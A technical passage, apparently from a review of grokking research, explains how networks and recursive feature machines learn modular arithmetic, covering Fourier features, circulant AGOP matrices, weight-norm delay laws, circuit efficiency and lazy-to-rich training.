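This is largest when φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, which is Gromov's condition. It is also larger when a neuron uses a single frequency. If a neuron divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each height falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2. The two products then add up to only 71% of the single-frequency product.

A network's margin can't exceed the correct answer's average lead over the wrong answers. Single-frequency neurons give the highest average lead for a given total weight. When they cover all frequencies evenly, with suitable phases, the correct answer leads every wrong answer by the same amount for every pair of inputs. The margin then equals the average lead, so no network with the same total weight can have a larger margin.

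A general theorem on penalized losses connects this argument to training. As the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the weights with the lowest penalized cross-entropy loss, which penalizes low probability for the correct answer, approach the largest margin possible for their size. However, the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent reaches those weights. The penalty also differs from ordinary weight decay because it adds up the cubes of the neurons' lengths rather than their squares. In a network of this kind, adding up squares would favor a few large neurons over many small ones.

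The same quantity matters at the start of training. He and colleagues showed that when all weights are small, cross-entropy loss is approximately a constant minus the total lead of the correct answers over the average answer. Gradient descent therefore increases this lead from the first step. For one-hot inputs, the utility in alternating gradient flows also measures this lead. The highest utility of a neuron of length 1 is √(2/27)/p^(3/2), and the largest margin is p/(p−1) times that.

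### Which frequency wins

With one-hot inputs, no frequency has an advantage in the task, so the random starting weights must determine which one a neuron learns. He et al. worked out how this happens in a network that squares its hidden values, uses the same input weights for both numbers, and trains on the whole table from very small weights.

A random neuron contains every frequency. Let α and β be the heights of one frequency's waves in the input and output weights, and let D = 2φ − ψ be the mismatch between the input phase φ and the output phase ψ. Early in training, these values approximately follow

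dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D.

These equations don't include the other frequencies or the other neurons. A frequency with D near zero grows immediately, while one with D near half a turn shrinks first. Larger waves also grow disproportionately faster. If the phases already match and α = √2β, the equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ², the same kind of growth as in the parity network. If one frequency starts at a height of 1.1 and another at 1, the second has only reached 10 when the first reaches 110, so a 10% lead has become a ratio of 11 to 1.

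He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies start with equal heights, the one with the smallest phase mismatch comes to dominate the neuron. In simulations with random heights, a larger initial height also helped a frequency dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism. Since every neuron starts with different random weights, a wide layer develops neurons at all frequencies, as the margin argument also requires. The equations don't cover networks with a trainable embedding, where all neurons share the same representation of the numbers, so they don't explain why such networks use only a few frequencies.

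These predictions concern individual neurons, whereas the AGOP measures the whole network's sensitivity to each input direction. Two networks can therefore have the same AGOP even if the frequencies are distributed differently across their neurons.

When He and colleagues hid a quarter of the table, all frequencies in a neuron grew during memorization, but at different rates. The network first learned training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero, and it learned those afterwards. Because this network gives the same output for a + b and b + a, memorizing one pair also gave it the correct answer to a hidden mirror image. About three quarters of the hidden pairs have their mirror image in the training set, so the network can answer those correctly without having learned anything about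 addition.

### Three stages of grokking

A theory of grokking must also explain how features form after the network has fitted its training data. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, divides training into three stages for a network with one hidden layer and squared loss:

1. In lazy learning, the output weights fit the training data using the random activations of the hidden layer, which barely changes.
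2. In independent feature learning, the gradient that reaches the hidden layer starts to contain information about the answers, and each neuron learns a feature separately.
3. In interactive feature learning, the neurons' features affect each other's gradients.

The first stage is memorization, and the second begins once the output weights have settled. Weight decay then leaves a small error that depends on the correct answers, so the gradient that reaches the hidden layer is approximately proportional to the strength of weight decay. Tian trained networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 71, and they grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero weight decay. The output weights changed first and the hidden weights later, which fits the explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that features form late because training begins in the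 lazy regime.

Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only source of the signal. According to Tian, useful information also reaches the hidden layer early, before the output weights have settled, and this can be enough without weight decay if the learning rate is high or the starting weights are small. Setting the output weights to zero at the start should then help, because it removes the random part of the early gradient. In Tian's experiments, this sped up feature learning, by a factor of ten in some deeper networks.

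During the second stage, each neuron's weights w follow the gradient uphill on an energy function,

E(w) = ½ Σ_c S_c²,

where S_c adds up, over the training pairs with answer c, how far the neuron's activation is above its overall average. The energy is high when the activation differs consistently between answers. A neuron without a nonlinear function would have zero energy on the full addition table. Among the pairs with a given answer, every number appears once as a and once as b, so the neuron's total activation is the same for every answer.

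Tian proved that when neurons square their inputs and the data is the full table with an odd modulus, every local maximum of the energy is a wave of a single frequency. For other groups, the maxima correspond to irreducible representations. The energy depends only on the data and the activation function, so one can list the possible features before training, whereas computing an AGOP requires a fitted predictor. The derivation assumes a wide hidden layer with weights still close to random, so it becomes less accurate as features form.

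In the third stage, neurons with similar activations push each other towards different features. Tian proved that once the hidden layer has learned some of the representations, the new energy has maxima only at the ones it hasn't learned. Alternating gradient flows describe the same effect in terms of the part of the answer that is still unexplained.

### How much of the table a network needs

The theory also gives a scaling law for the amount of training data needed. With few training pairs, the energy changes shape and its maxima may no longer be waves. Tian proved that for a group with M elements, on the order of d²M log M random pairs are enough, with high probability, to preserve the maxima for a d-dimensional representation. For modular addition d is 1, so the required fraction of the M² possible pairs shrinks in proportion to (log M)/M. From M = 23 to M = 127, it should fall by a factor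 of about 3.6. In experiments with many moduli, the boundary between memorization and generalization followed this curve closely. Because of the d² factor, higher-dimensional representations may need much more data. For example, the four-dimensional standard representation of permutations of five objects may need 16 times as much as a one-dimensional representation.

The law describes the data needed for generalizing features to exist as maxima, but not how long a network takes to reach them. Near the boundary, memorizing and generalizing maxima can coexist, and which one the network reaches then depends on the optimizer. Tian trained networks on 20% of the table modulo 127. Networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned waves and generalized, while those with a rate of 0.005 reached a memorizing solution, even though its energy was much higher than that of the waves.

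## Grokking in a kernel machine that learns features

Recursive feature machines (RFMs) also grok, although they don't use gradient descent. An RFM alternates between fitting a kernel machine and reweighting its input by the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Without a ridge constant, each fit reproduces every training answer exactly, so the training loss is zero in every round. If test accuracy still rises, the cause must be the reweighting, because each fit depends only on the training data and the current feature matrix M.

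Radhakrishnan and colleagues first saw this on their pictures of airplanes and trucks with a star in the corner, where the RFM's test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%. The training set had 500 airplanes and 53 trucks, while the test set had 800 of each. Labeling every picture an airplane would be correct for 90% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures, and the RFM's first fit did little better. For this task, the machine only had to find one small pattern and ignore the rest of the picture. In modular arithmetic, however, every number matters equally, so the machine can't succeed by discarding some of its inputs.

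### Eight rounds without visible progress

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues trained RFMs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. They used one-hot inputs, Gaussian and quadratic kernels, and the exponent s = 1/2. With the quadratic kernel, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed for about eight rounds, then accuracy rose sharply to 100%. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* reproduced the result by training on random halves of the operation table.

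An accuracy near zero is worse than guessing, which would give 1.6%. This happens because the first fit scores each possible answer for a hidden cell by adding a score for the cell's row to a score for its column. Every answer appears exactly once in each row and column of an addition table, so if the hidden answer is 5, no visible cell in the same row or column contains a 5, and both scores tend to favor other answers.

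A fixed kernel improves only slowly with more data. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues proved that a model that treats all numbers alike and still behaves like a fixed kernel must see at least a constant fraction of all pairs, however large the modulus is, to reach a small error on modular addition. An RFM starts out as a kernel of this kind, but its reweighting lets it treat different numbers differently.

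The test loss is an average over 61 outputs, 60 of which should be zero, so a flat loss could hide a slow improvement in the correct output. Mallinar and colleagues therefore plotted the loss for the correct output alone. It was just as flat, and it fell at the same time as the average loss.

### Stripes in the feature matrix

After the last round, M is a table with 122 rows and columns, one for each number in each of the two input positions. For addition and subtraction, its four 61×61 blocks have the form

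M = [ A  Cᵀ ; C  A ],

where the semicolon separates the upper blocks from the lower ones. A relates numbers in the same position. It has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. C relates a number in the first position to a number in the second, and it is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the right. Here is a circulant for p = 5:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
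|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **4** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each entry depends only on the column number minus the row number, modulo 5, so equal entries form diagonal stripes. Some learned blocks have stripes along the opposite diagonals instead, and Mallinar and colleagues call both kinds circulant. For multiplication and division, the stripes appear only after reordering the nonzero numbers by their discrete logarithms.

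A short calculation shows why such a matrix helps with addition. Write c(m) for the entry of C on the stripe where column minus row equals m. If the pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) have no number in common in the same position, their similarity under the quadratic kernel is, apart from a constant contributed by A,

(c(a−b′) + c(a′−b))².

The two stripes are the same exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. Pairs with the same sum therefore add one entry of C to itself, while other pairs add two different entries. If the entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, the square of the result averages 1.33 in the first case and 1.17 in the second. The machine can thus group 3 + 5 with 1 + 7, although the two pairs share no number. If all entries of C were equal, this difference would disappear.

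Conversely, a predictor that already adds correctly, by multiplying the input for i by the input for j and assigning the product to the answer i + j, has a circulant AGOP. The diagonal blocks are the identity matrix, and c(m) is the share of training pairs for which a − b = m. The stripes appear because a random half of the table contains slightly more pairs with some differences than with others. Since circulant features also help a machine to add, this explains why the pattern can persist, but not how it first arises in the RFM.

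### Training sets that are too symmetrical

*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* describes training sets from which the RFM never learns to add. In one experiment on addition modulo 61, the RFM trained on all 3,660 pairs of different numbers and was tested on the 61 pairs of the form (a, a). Test accuracy was 0%. With the Gaussian kernel, moving one random pair from the training set to the test set raised test accuracy to 98%. With the quadratic kernel, moving 100 pairs raised it to 62%, and moving 200 raised it to 91%.

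In the original training set, every pair (a, b) comes with its mirror image (b, a), which has the same answer. The learned C had a single stripe, linking each number to the same number in the other position. This matrix encodes the rule that order doesn't matter, which doesn't help with 7 + 7 because that pair is its own mirror image. Removing one pair but not its mirror image breaks the symmetry. When the team removed pairs together with their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero no matter how many they removed.

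The matrix also predicts which hidden pairs the machine gets right. The team started an RFM from this one-stripe matrix and trained it on a random half of the table modulo 29. It memorized the training pairs and got exactly those hidden pairs right whose mirror images it had seen. The one-stripe matrix is circulant, so a circulant C is not enough by itself for the machine to learn the general rule. The attention-free network of He and colleagues also learned mirror images first, but it later learned the general rule for addition.

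### Measuring progress during the plateau

Mallinar and colleagues used two progress measures to check whether the features were improving while accuracy was flat. The first, circulant deviation, measures how much the entries of C vary along its stripes. It is the sum of the squared differences between each entry and its stripe's average, divided by the sum of the squared entries of C. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) has a deviation of 0. Changing the last 2 to a 5 makes one stripe uneven and raises the deviation to 6/36, or 0.17.

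The second measure, AGOP alignment, is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the AGOP of the finished model. It doesn't require any knowledge of stripes or discrete logarithms, so it can be applied to other tasks.

Circulant deviation fell almost in a straight line over the first ten rounds, and AGOP alignment rose gradually over the same period. The rise in alignment is informative because it was already under way while the test loss was flat. The final alignment means little, because it compares the finished model with itself and is always 1. A high starting value also means little, because two AGOPs never have a negative cosine similarity.

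Zhu and colleagues proved that a kernel machine's AGOP can be accurate while its predictions are still poor when the target depends on a few directions. The RFM's behavior on modular arithmetic suggests that something similar can happen when all directions matter.

Neither measure could have predicted the jump. Using circulant deviation requires knowing that the solution is circulant and, for multiplication, how to order the numbers. Computing AGOP alignment requires the finished model.

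### Whether the jump is a mirage

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sudden appearance of abilities in large language models may be an artifact of the chosen metric. An almost-right answer counts as wrong when measuring accuracy, so accuracy can jump even while a continuous measure such as the loss improves steadily.

Mallinar and colleagues conclude that jumps of this kind aren't generally a mirage. In their RFMs the training loss is always zero, and the test loss is as flat as the accuracy before the jump, so replacing accuracy with loss doesn't reveal any progress. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the mirage claim. But circulant deviation, a continuous measure, shows that the features improve steadily, so only the model's performance really jumps. Someone who stopped training after seven rounds would have seen no sign in the loss or accuracy that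 a few more rounds would solve the task.

The result differs when the amount of data varies instead of the number of rounds. For addition modulo 97, test accuracy after 30 rounds rose sharply when about 25% of the examples were used for training, while test loss fell gradually as that fraction grew. Mallinar and colleagues accept that this jump may be an artifact of measuring accuracy. They couldn't test jumps that depend on model size, because a kernel machine corresponds to an infinitely wide network.

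They also trained one RFM on two tasks at once, a + b and a² + b² modulo 61, with an extra input indicating which task to solve. Accuracy jumped twice, first for a + b and later for a² + b². In a model that learns many skills, each skill could have its own plateau, and accuracy averaged over all the skills would look smoother than accuracy on any one.

### Supplying the features in advance

If the RFM fails to generalize during the plateau because it lacks circulant features, an ordinary kernel machine should generalize when given them. Mallinar and colleagues tested this by filling the first column of C with random numbers between 0 and 1 and shifting it to produce the other columns. They transformed the inputs with the resulting block matrix and fitted a Gaussian kernel machine once, without feature learning. It generalized on both addition and multiplication and did better than the RFMs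 that learned their features.

The exact entries of C therefore don't matter much, as long as they vary. This agrees with the similarity calculation, in which almost any uneven circulant gives an advantage to pairs with the same sum. But the experiment doesn't show that the kernel machine could discover the structure, because the random matrix already contains the cyclic order of the numbers, or for multiplication their order by discrete logarithm, which one-hot inputs leave out.

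In another test, the team took the matrix M from each round of an RFM trained on addition modulo 97 and made its C block exactly circulant by copying the first column along the stripes. Kernel machines using the corrected matrices generalized in earlier rounds than the RFM itself, so the useful pattern was partly present before the jump but mixed with irregularities. Nanda and colleagues likewise improved their transformer's accuracy during the plateau by keeping only the key frequencies.

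### The same features in neural networks

Mallinar and colleagues then trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs, using half of the table modulo 61 and weight decay. Both the neural feature matrix WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP had circulant blocks after training. The neural feature ansatz with s = 1/2 fitted well:

| Task | Correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP |
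|---|---|
| Addition | 0.955 |
| Subtraction | 0.942 |
| Multiplication | 0.924 |
| Division | 0.929 |

Circulant deviation and AGOP alignment improved for about five to ten passes through the training data while the test loss stayed high. The improvement was less uniform than in the RFM. Alignment rose early for all four tasks, but circulant deviation began to fall later for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division.

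Random circulant features helped networks too. When trained on only 17.5% of the pairs, or about 650, networks with inputs transformed this way reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes and with little delay. Networks with ordinary one-hot inputs still hadn't reached it after 3,000 passes.

Mallinar and colleagues also tested the effect of penalizing the trace of the AGOP during training. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the average squared size of the output's derivatives. Under the ansatz, penalizing it should have an effect similar to weight decay on the first layer, which penalizes the trace of WᵀW. The two penalties aren't identical even if the ansatz holds exactly, because with s = 1/2 the trace of WᵀW corresponds to the trace of the AGOP's square root. Networks trained on 40% of the addition table with plain gradient descent didn't reach 100% test accuracy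 without a penalty, but they grokked with either weight decay or the trace penalty.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, tested a penalty of the same kind on several tasks. The average number of passes before a network grokked, over ten random starts, was:

| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 265 | 166 |
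| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared loss | 7,630 | 1,170 |

These results are causal evidence that reducing a network's sensitivity to its input can speed up grokking. They are weaker evidence that the AGOP is the mechanism, because the penalty reduces all derivatives and has no built-in preference for circulants. Walker and colleagues explain the effect differently: they argue that the gradients at each training example tend to become multiples of that example. If the inputs were one-hot and every gradient were an exact multiple of its example, the block C would only mark which pairs are in the training set. A random set of pairs doesn't form stripes, so complete alignment is incompatible with circulant features.

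### Circulants and the Fourier transform

Circulant matrices have a special relation to waves. Let v be a wave of frequency k, written with complex numbers as vⱼ = e^(2πikj/p), where the i in the exponent is the square root of −1. Row r of the product Cv is

Σⱼ c(j−r)vⱼ = vᵣ Σₘ c(m)e^(2πikm/p).

The last sum doesn't depend on r, so multiplying a wave by a circulant changes only its height and phase. A circulant C therefore links the wave of frequency k in one number only to the wave of frequency k in the other. The quadratic kernel then supplies the products of these two waves that the Fourier multiplication algorithm requires.

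The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies for this algorithm, but it also works when all the frequencies are used. In the earlier example of 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores from the three frequencies added up to 3 for the correct answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. Doubling these sums and adding 1 for the constant wave gives 7 and 0. Dividing by 7 then gives 1 and 0, so the output is exactly the one-hot code of the correct answer.

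Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features carries out this full version. Their theorem is for subtraction, and a similar argument covers addition. It makes three main assumptions:

- The training data contain all p² pairs.
- Each possible answer ℓ has its own kernel machine, with a quadratic kernel and no ridge constant.
- The feature matrix for answer ℓ has zeros in its diagonal blocks, while its other two blocks are the circulant that shifts a list by ℓ places and the transpose of that circulant.

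An actual RFM sees only part of the table and uses one feature matrix for all answers. Because the theorem uses the full table as training data, it doesn't cover generalization to hidden pairs. It also takes the matrices as given instead of learning them, and they already contain much of the solution, because the 1s in the block for answer ℓ mark the pairs of numbers that differ by ℓ.

The AGOP wouldn't produce these matrices from the full table either. Every difference between two numbers is equally common there, so the blocks that link the two positions would be constant for a predictor that adds or subtracts correctly. Mallinar and colleagues only conjecture that the same Fourier representation explains how RFMs learn from part of the table.

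They also infer from the theorem that the kernel machine and the Fourier algorithm agree on inputs other than one-hot codes. This is only approximately true. If the two halves of the input are u and v, the fitted machine also contains the term

(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(Σuᵢ)(Σvᵢ))/(2p + 2),

which the published proof leaves out. It is zero for one-hot inputs, and for a fixed input it shrinks as p grows.

### All frequencies or a few

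The circulant features that RFMs and one-hidden-layer networks learn for modular arithmetic are not low-rank, although a low-rank solution to modular addition also exists. One frequency is enough to place a and b on a circle, and the two positions have four coordinates. If the predictor multiplies the positions as complex numbers and picks the nearest answer, its AGOP has rank 4. With this solution, filling in an addition table might resemble completing a low-rank matrix, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that linear RFMs can do.

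In modular arithmetic, reweighting by the AGOP discards little and mainly changes which pairs of inputs count as similar. The common interpretation of the AGOP's top eigenvectors as the few directions that matter therefore doesn't fit this case, though it works for the star in the corner and for sparse parity.

Like the kernel machine, neural networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer use nearly every frequency, so the contrast with the transformer's five key frequencies isn't one between kernel machines and neural networks. Networks with a trainable embedding typically use only a handful. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also found few frequencies, along with low-rank weights, in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another. Circulant blocks are compatible with both kinds of solution, since a circulant can contain all frequencies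 or only a few.

### Do explanations based on networks fail?

Mallinar and colleagues argue that because a kernel machine groks in their experiments, a general explanation of grokking can't depend on the size of a network's weights, the efficiency of its circuits or its optimizer. They also reject a switch from lazy to rich training as a general explanation.

If a general explanation must cover every case of grokking, the argument rules out any explanation that relies on something found only in networks. But it doesn't show that these explanations are wrong for networks, where grokking may have other causes. In the team's own experiment with plain gradient descent, a penalty on the weights decided whether the network generalized. The same standard would also rule out feature learning as a general explanation, because Xu and colleagues proved that ridge regression can grok with features that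 never change.

The objection to the lazy-to-rich explanation is weaker than it looks. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) studied a two-layer network that groks on polynomial regression without regularization. The network starts by fitting the data as a kernel machine with its initial features, and the features change later. Mallinar and colleagues object that an RFM's features improve from the first rounds, with no separate lazy phase. But an RFM's first fit is itself a kernel machine with unlearned features. The RFM completes this fit in one round, while a lazy network takes many steps, so an RFM's curves could never show a long lazy phase. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, which Mallinar and Belkin coauthored, suggests future work on a possible link between symmetry breaking in RFMs and the lazy-to-rich transition.

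Weight size may also play a role in RFMs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues argue that the RFM's updates approximate a fit with a penalty on large weights. If they're right, the kernel machine isn't a counterexample to explanations of grokking based on weight size.

The evidence for this reply is incomplete. Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked the approximation on modular addition only after the last round of training, not during the plateau. Mallinar and colleagues also used no ridge constant, so a preference for small weights could only have affected which exact fit was found. A more direct test would be to write M as WᵀW and track the size of W and the kernel machine's coefficients from round to round. If their total size rose while the features were improving, the reply would be hard to defend.

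### Rounds and training steps

An RFM's plateau can't be compared directly with a network's. In each round, the RFM solves a system of equations for the entire training set (about 1,860 examples for half of the table modulo 61) and then replaces its whole feature matrix, whereas a gradient step changes every weight slightly. In the networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained, five to ten passes through the data amount to roughly 300 to 600 steps. The number of rounds also depends on arbitrary settings such as the exponent s, much as the number of steps depends on the learning rate.

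"Delay" also means something different in the two cases. In a network, it is the time between fitting the training data and generalizing, which both result from the same gradual process. The RFM fits its training data immediately by construction, so its delay is only the rounds it needs to learn features. The RFM therefore can't explain why gradient descent reaches a memorizing solution first, or why some networks take a million steps to leave it.

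RFMs and networks also respond differently to imperfect data. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak trained both on half of the addition table modulo 61, with up to 32% of the training answers wrong. The networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, while that of the RFMs collapsed, leaving a gap of 68 percentage points at the highest noise level. RFMs also did much worse when Pasternak drew the training pairs at random with replacement, so some pairs were repeated and there were fewer distinct ones.

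The failure comes mostly from the features. A plain Laplace kernel machine was almost perfect at every noise level when it used the first-layer activations of a network trained with 16% wrong answers. Random circulant features also helped considerably. Pasternak's modified RFM, which transforms the training answers before each fit and uses a stronger ridge constant, closed 64% of the gap on average. With clean data, the AGOP and gradient descent lead to similar circulant features, but gradient descent finds them much more reliably when some of the answers are wrong.

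## How weight size and competing solutions set the delay

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why neural networks take so long to leave a memorizing solution. The proposed causes are weights that are too large, a memorizing circuit that still works, features that barely change, and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Weight decay has a different role in each explanation.

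### Large weights that shrink slowly

The norm of a network's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. Liu and colleagues fixed the norm at a series of values and minimized the training loss at each one. On small training sets, a plot of training loss against the norm is L-shaped. The loss is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and close to zero at every larger norm. The plot of test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm w_c.

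A network that starts at a norm w₀ far above w_c soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, but its test loss is high. The training loss is then almost flat, so weight decay is the main force still moving the weights. If weight decay shrinks the norm at a rate γ, the norm after time t is w₀e^(−γt), and it reaches w_c at about

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Halving the weight decay rate doubles the delay. Liu and colleagues confirmed this with a small network trained to imitate another network that had random weights. When they doubled the usual starting weights, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy didn't depend on it. With half the usual starting weights, the network generalized quickly at every weight decay setting.

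Producing a delay on MNIST required cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the starting weights. A network trained on 1,000 movie reviews, with starting weights six times their usual size, finished fitting the training data within 100 steps and began to generalize at around 1,000. A network that predicts a property of molecules grokked with tripled starting weights and no weight decay, so something besides weight decay must also favor solutions that generalize.

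Arithmetic networks grok with ordinary starting weights, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how the network represents the numbers. A network that treats p numbers as unrelated symbols has to store on the order of p² answers, which takes large weights. Once its representation reflects the numbers' order, it has to distinguish only about p cases, so the weights it needed for memorizing are too large. In their experiments, the weight norm rose during memorization and fell below its starting value when the network generalized. Holding the norm at a small constant value nearly eliminated the delay.

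### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let V_mem be the squared norm when the network has memorized its training data, and V_post the squared norm after it has generalized. Under their assumptions, the number of steps in between is

T_grok − T_mem = Θ((1/γ) ln(V_mem/V_post)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and γ is proportional to the learning rate times the strength of weight decay.

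The experiments on addition modulo 97 used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each step of weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999, so it multiplies the squared norm by about 0.998, a reduction of 0.002. The squared norm was typically about 3,900 at memorization and 300 after generalization. Weight decay alone would take about 1,280 steps to shrink it that much (the natural logarithm of 3,900/300, which is 2.56, divided by 0.002). The measured delay averaged 1,000 steps over ten runs.

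Across 293 runs, most of them on modular addition, the main trends agreed with the formula. Where grokking was reliable, the time to generalize was roughly proportional to 1/(weight decay), with R² = 0.97, and to 1/(learning rate), with R² = 0.92. Across seven moduli, the correlation between the measured delay and the delay the formula predicts from the norms was 0.91.

Despite these fits, individual predictions can have large errors. From modulus 53 to modulus 127, the logarithm of the norm ratio fell by a factor of 1.7, but the average delay fell by a factor of 3.6, from 2,086 steps to 585. When Truong and colleagues predicted the delay at the moment of memorization, they were off by 34.6% on average. They also report that the squared norm shrank at a rate of 0.0014 per step and conclude that their optimizer, AdamW, speeds up the shrinkage. But weight decay alone would give a rate of 0.002,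 so the gradients must have slowed the shrinkage.

With a weight decay of 5, no network grokked, because the weights never grew large enough for memorization. None grokked at 0.01 or below either, but those runs ended after 15,000 steps. The formula predicts a delay of around 100,000 steps at 0.01, so the runs were too short to test it.

The theorem covers only networks in which weight decay drives the change. Mehendale and Chopra trained networks with one hidden layer and squared loss on addition modulo 97. The networks reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps with no weight decay and 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. The formula can't describe these networks, since it gives an infinite delay when weight decay is zero.

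### Two circuits in competition

Shrinking the weights helps only if the generalizing solution can work with smaller weights than the memorizing one. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) try to explain why it can. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm.

Once a network answers every training example correctly, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy loss by making the answers more confident. But they require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. If two circuits both give the right answers, the more efficient one produces the same logits with smaller weights, so training can lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by strengthening it and weakening the other. Grokking follows if the general circuit is more efficient but forms more slowly.

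Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed. The simulation grokked when the correct table needed smaller weights to produce the same outputs and was slower to learn. When the correct table needed larger weights, the test loss never fell, and when the two tables were learned equally fast, there was no delay. This shows that the conditions are sufficient for grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

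The amount of training data determines which circuit has the smaller squared weight norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing one example adds 1 to the squared norm, while a circuit for addition adds 1,000 however many examples there are. Memorizing then has the smaller norm below 1,000 examples and the larger norm above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so it doesn't move the crossover.

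To measure the weight norm each solution needs, the researchers trained some transformers on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and others on enough of the addition table modulo 113 to learn the rotation circuit. For logits of a given size, the norm of the memorizing networks grew with the number of training examples, while the norm of the networks that learned the rotation circuit stayed the same. Both norms varied considerably between random seeds.

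The account also predicted a new effect, ungrokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table and then continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain number of examples, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. This threshold was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. The networks lost the rotation circuit even though it already answered all the remaining examples correctly. The account explains this loss by training's preference for the circuit that needs smaller weights.

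Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples and found at least six clear cases of semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late but stops short of 100%. One network stopped at 83%. Another stayed at around 55% for ten million epochs, then reached 100% as its norm suddenly dropped.

But the critical dataset size varies, because the result depends on where training starts as well as on which circuit needs smaller weights. Networks that had already generalized fell to about 70% test accuracy when training continued on 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights reached about 70% on roughly 2,000.

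Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is that it relies on weight decay, since grokking also occurs without it. They suggest that gradient descent may itself tend to produce efficient circuits, as weight decay does. They also assume that the general circuit forms slowly. Theories that follow gradient descent step by step try to explain why it does.

### From lazy to rich training

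*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, by Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, attributes the delay to a lazy start, after which the features change too late. Their main example is a network with N hidden units,

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²,

which learns the square of one unknown combination of D inputs. A larger output scale α makes training lazier, as Chizat and colleagues had shown. The constant ε controls how well the starting features suit the task, because the target is quadratic and ε sets the size of the quadratic term in φ.

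With its features fixed, the network needs on the order of D²/(2ε) examples, or 10,000 for D = 100 and ε = 0.5. A network that learns features needs only on the order of D. Grokking is possible between these two amounts, where there are enough examples for a network that learns features but too few for one that keeps its starting features. In the experiments, raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. At very large α, the network never generalized well.

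Changing α doesn't change the starting weights, so it shouldn't affect the delay if large weights are the cause. Yet lowering α alone gradually removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while the norm of its weights rose. They argue that large starting weights delay generalization by making training lazy.

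According to *Position* (2025), the delay depends on how large the network's initial output is relative to the target. Smaller starting weights, a smaller output scale and larger target values each reduce this ratio and remove the delay.

Weight decay can still affect when the change happens. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyzes a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one. Without weight decay, the transition tends to come later and be less sharp. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) classes a theory by Lyu, Jin and colleagues as a lazy-to-rich account, and describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

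The lazy-to-rich account doesn't explain why deeper networks trained with cross-entropy loss often fail to generalize at all without weight decay. A lazy network should eventually leave the lazy regime if training continues.

### Rounding errors that stop learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that training often effectively stops. Computers usually store a network's numbers to 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits. At this precision, adding 0.000000001 to 1 gives exactly 1.

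The function that turns logits into probabilities, called softmax, adds up numbers of very different sizes. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 and the correct answer's logit is 25 higher than each of the 112 others. The probability of the correct answer should be

1/(1 + 112e⁻²⁵) = 1/(1 + 0.0000000016).

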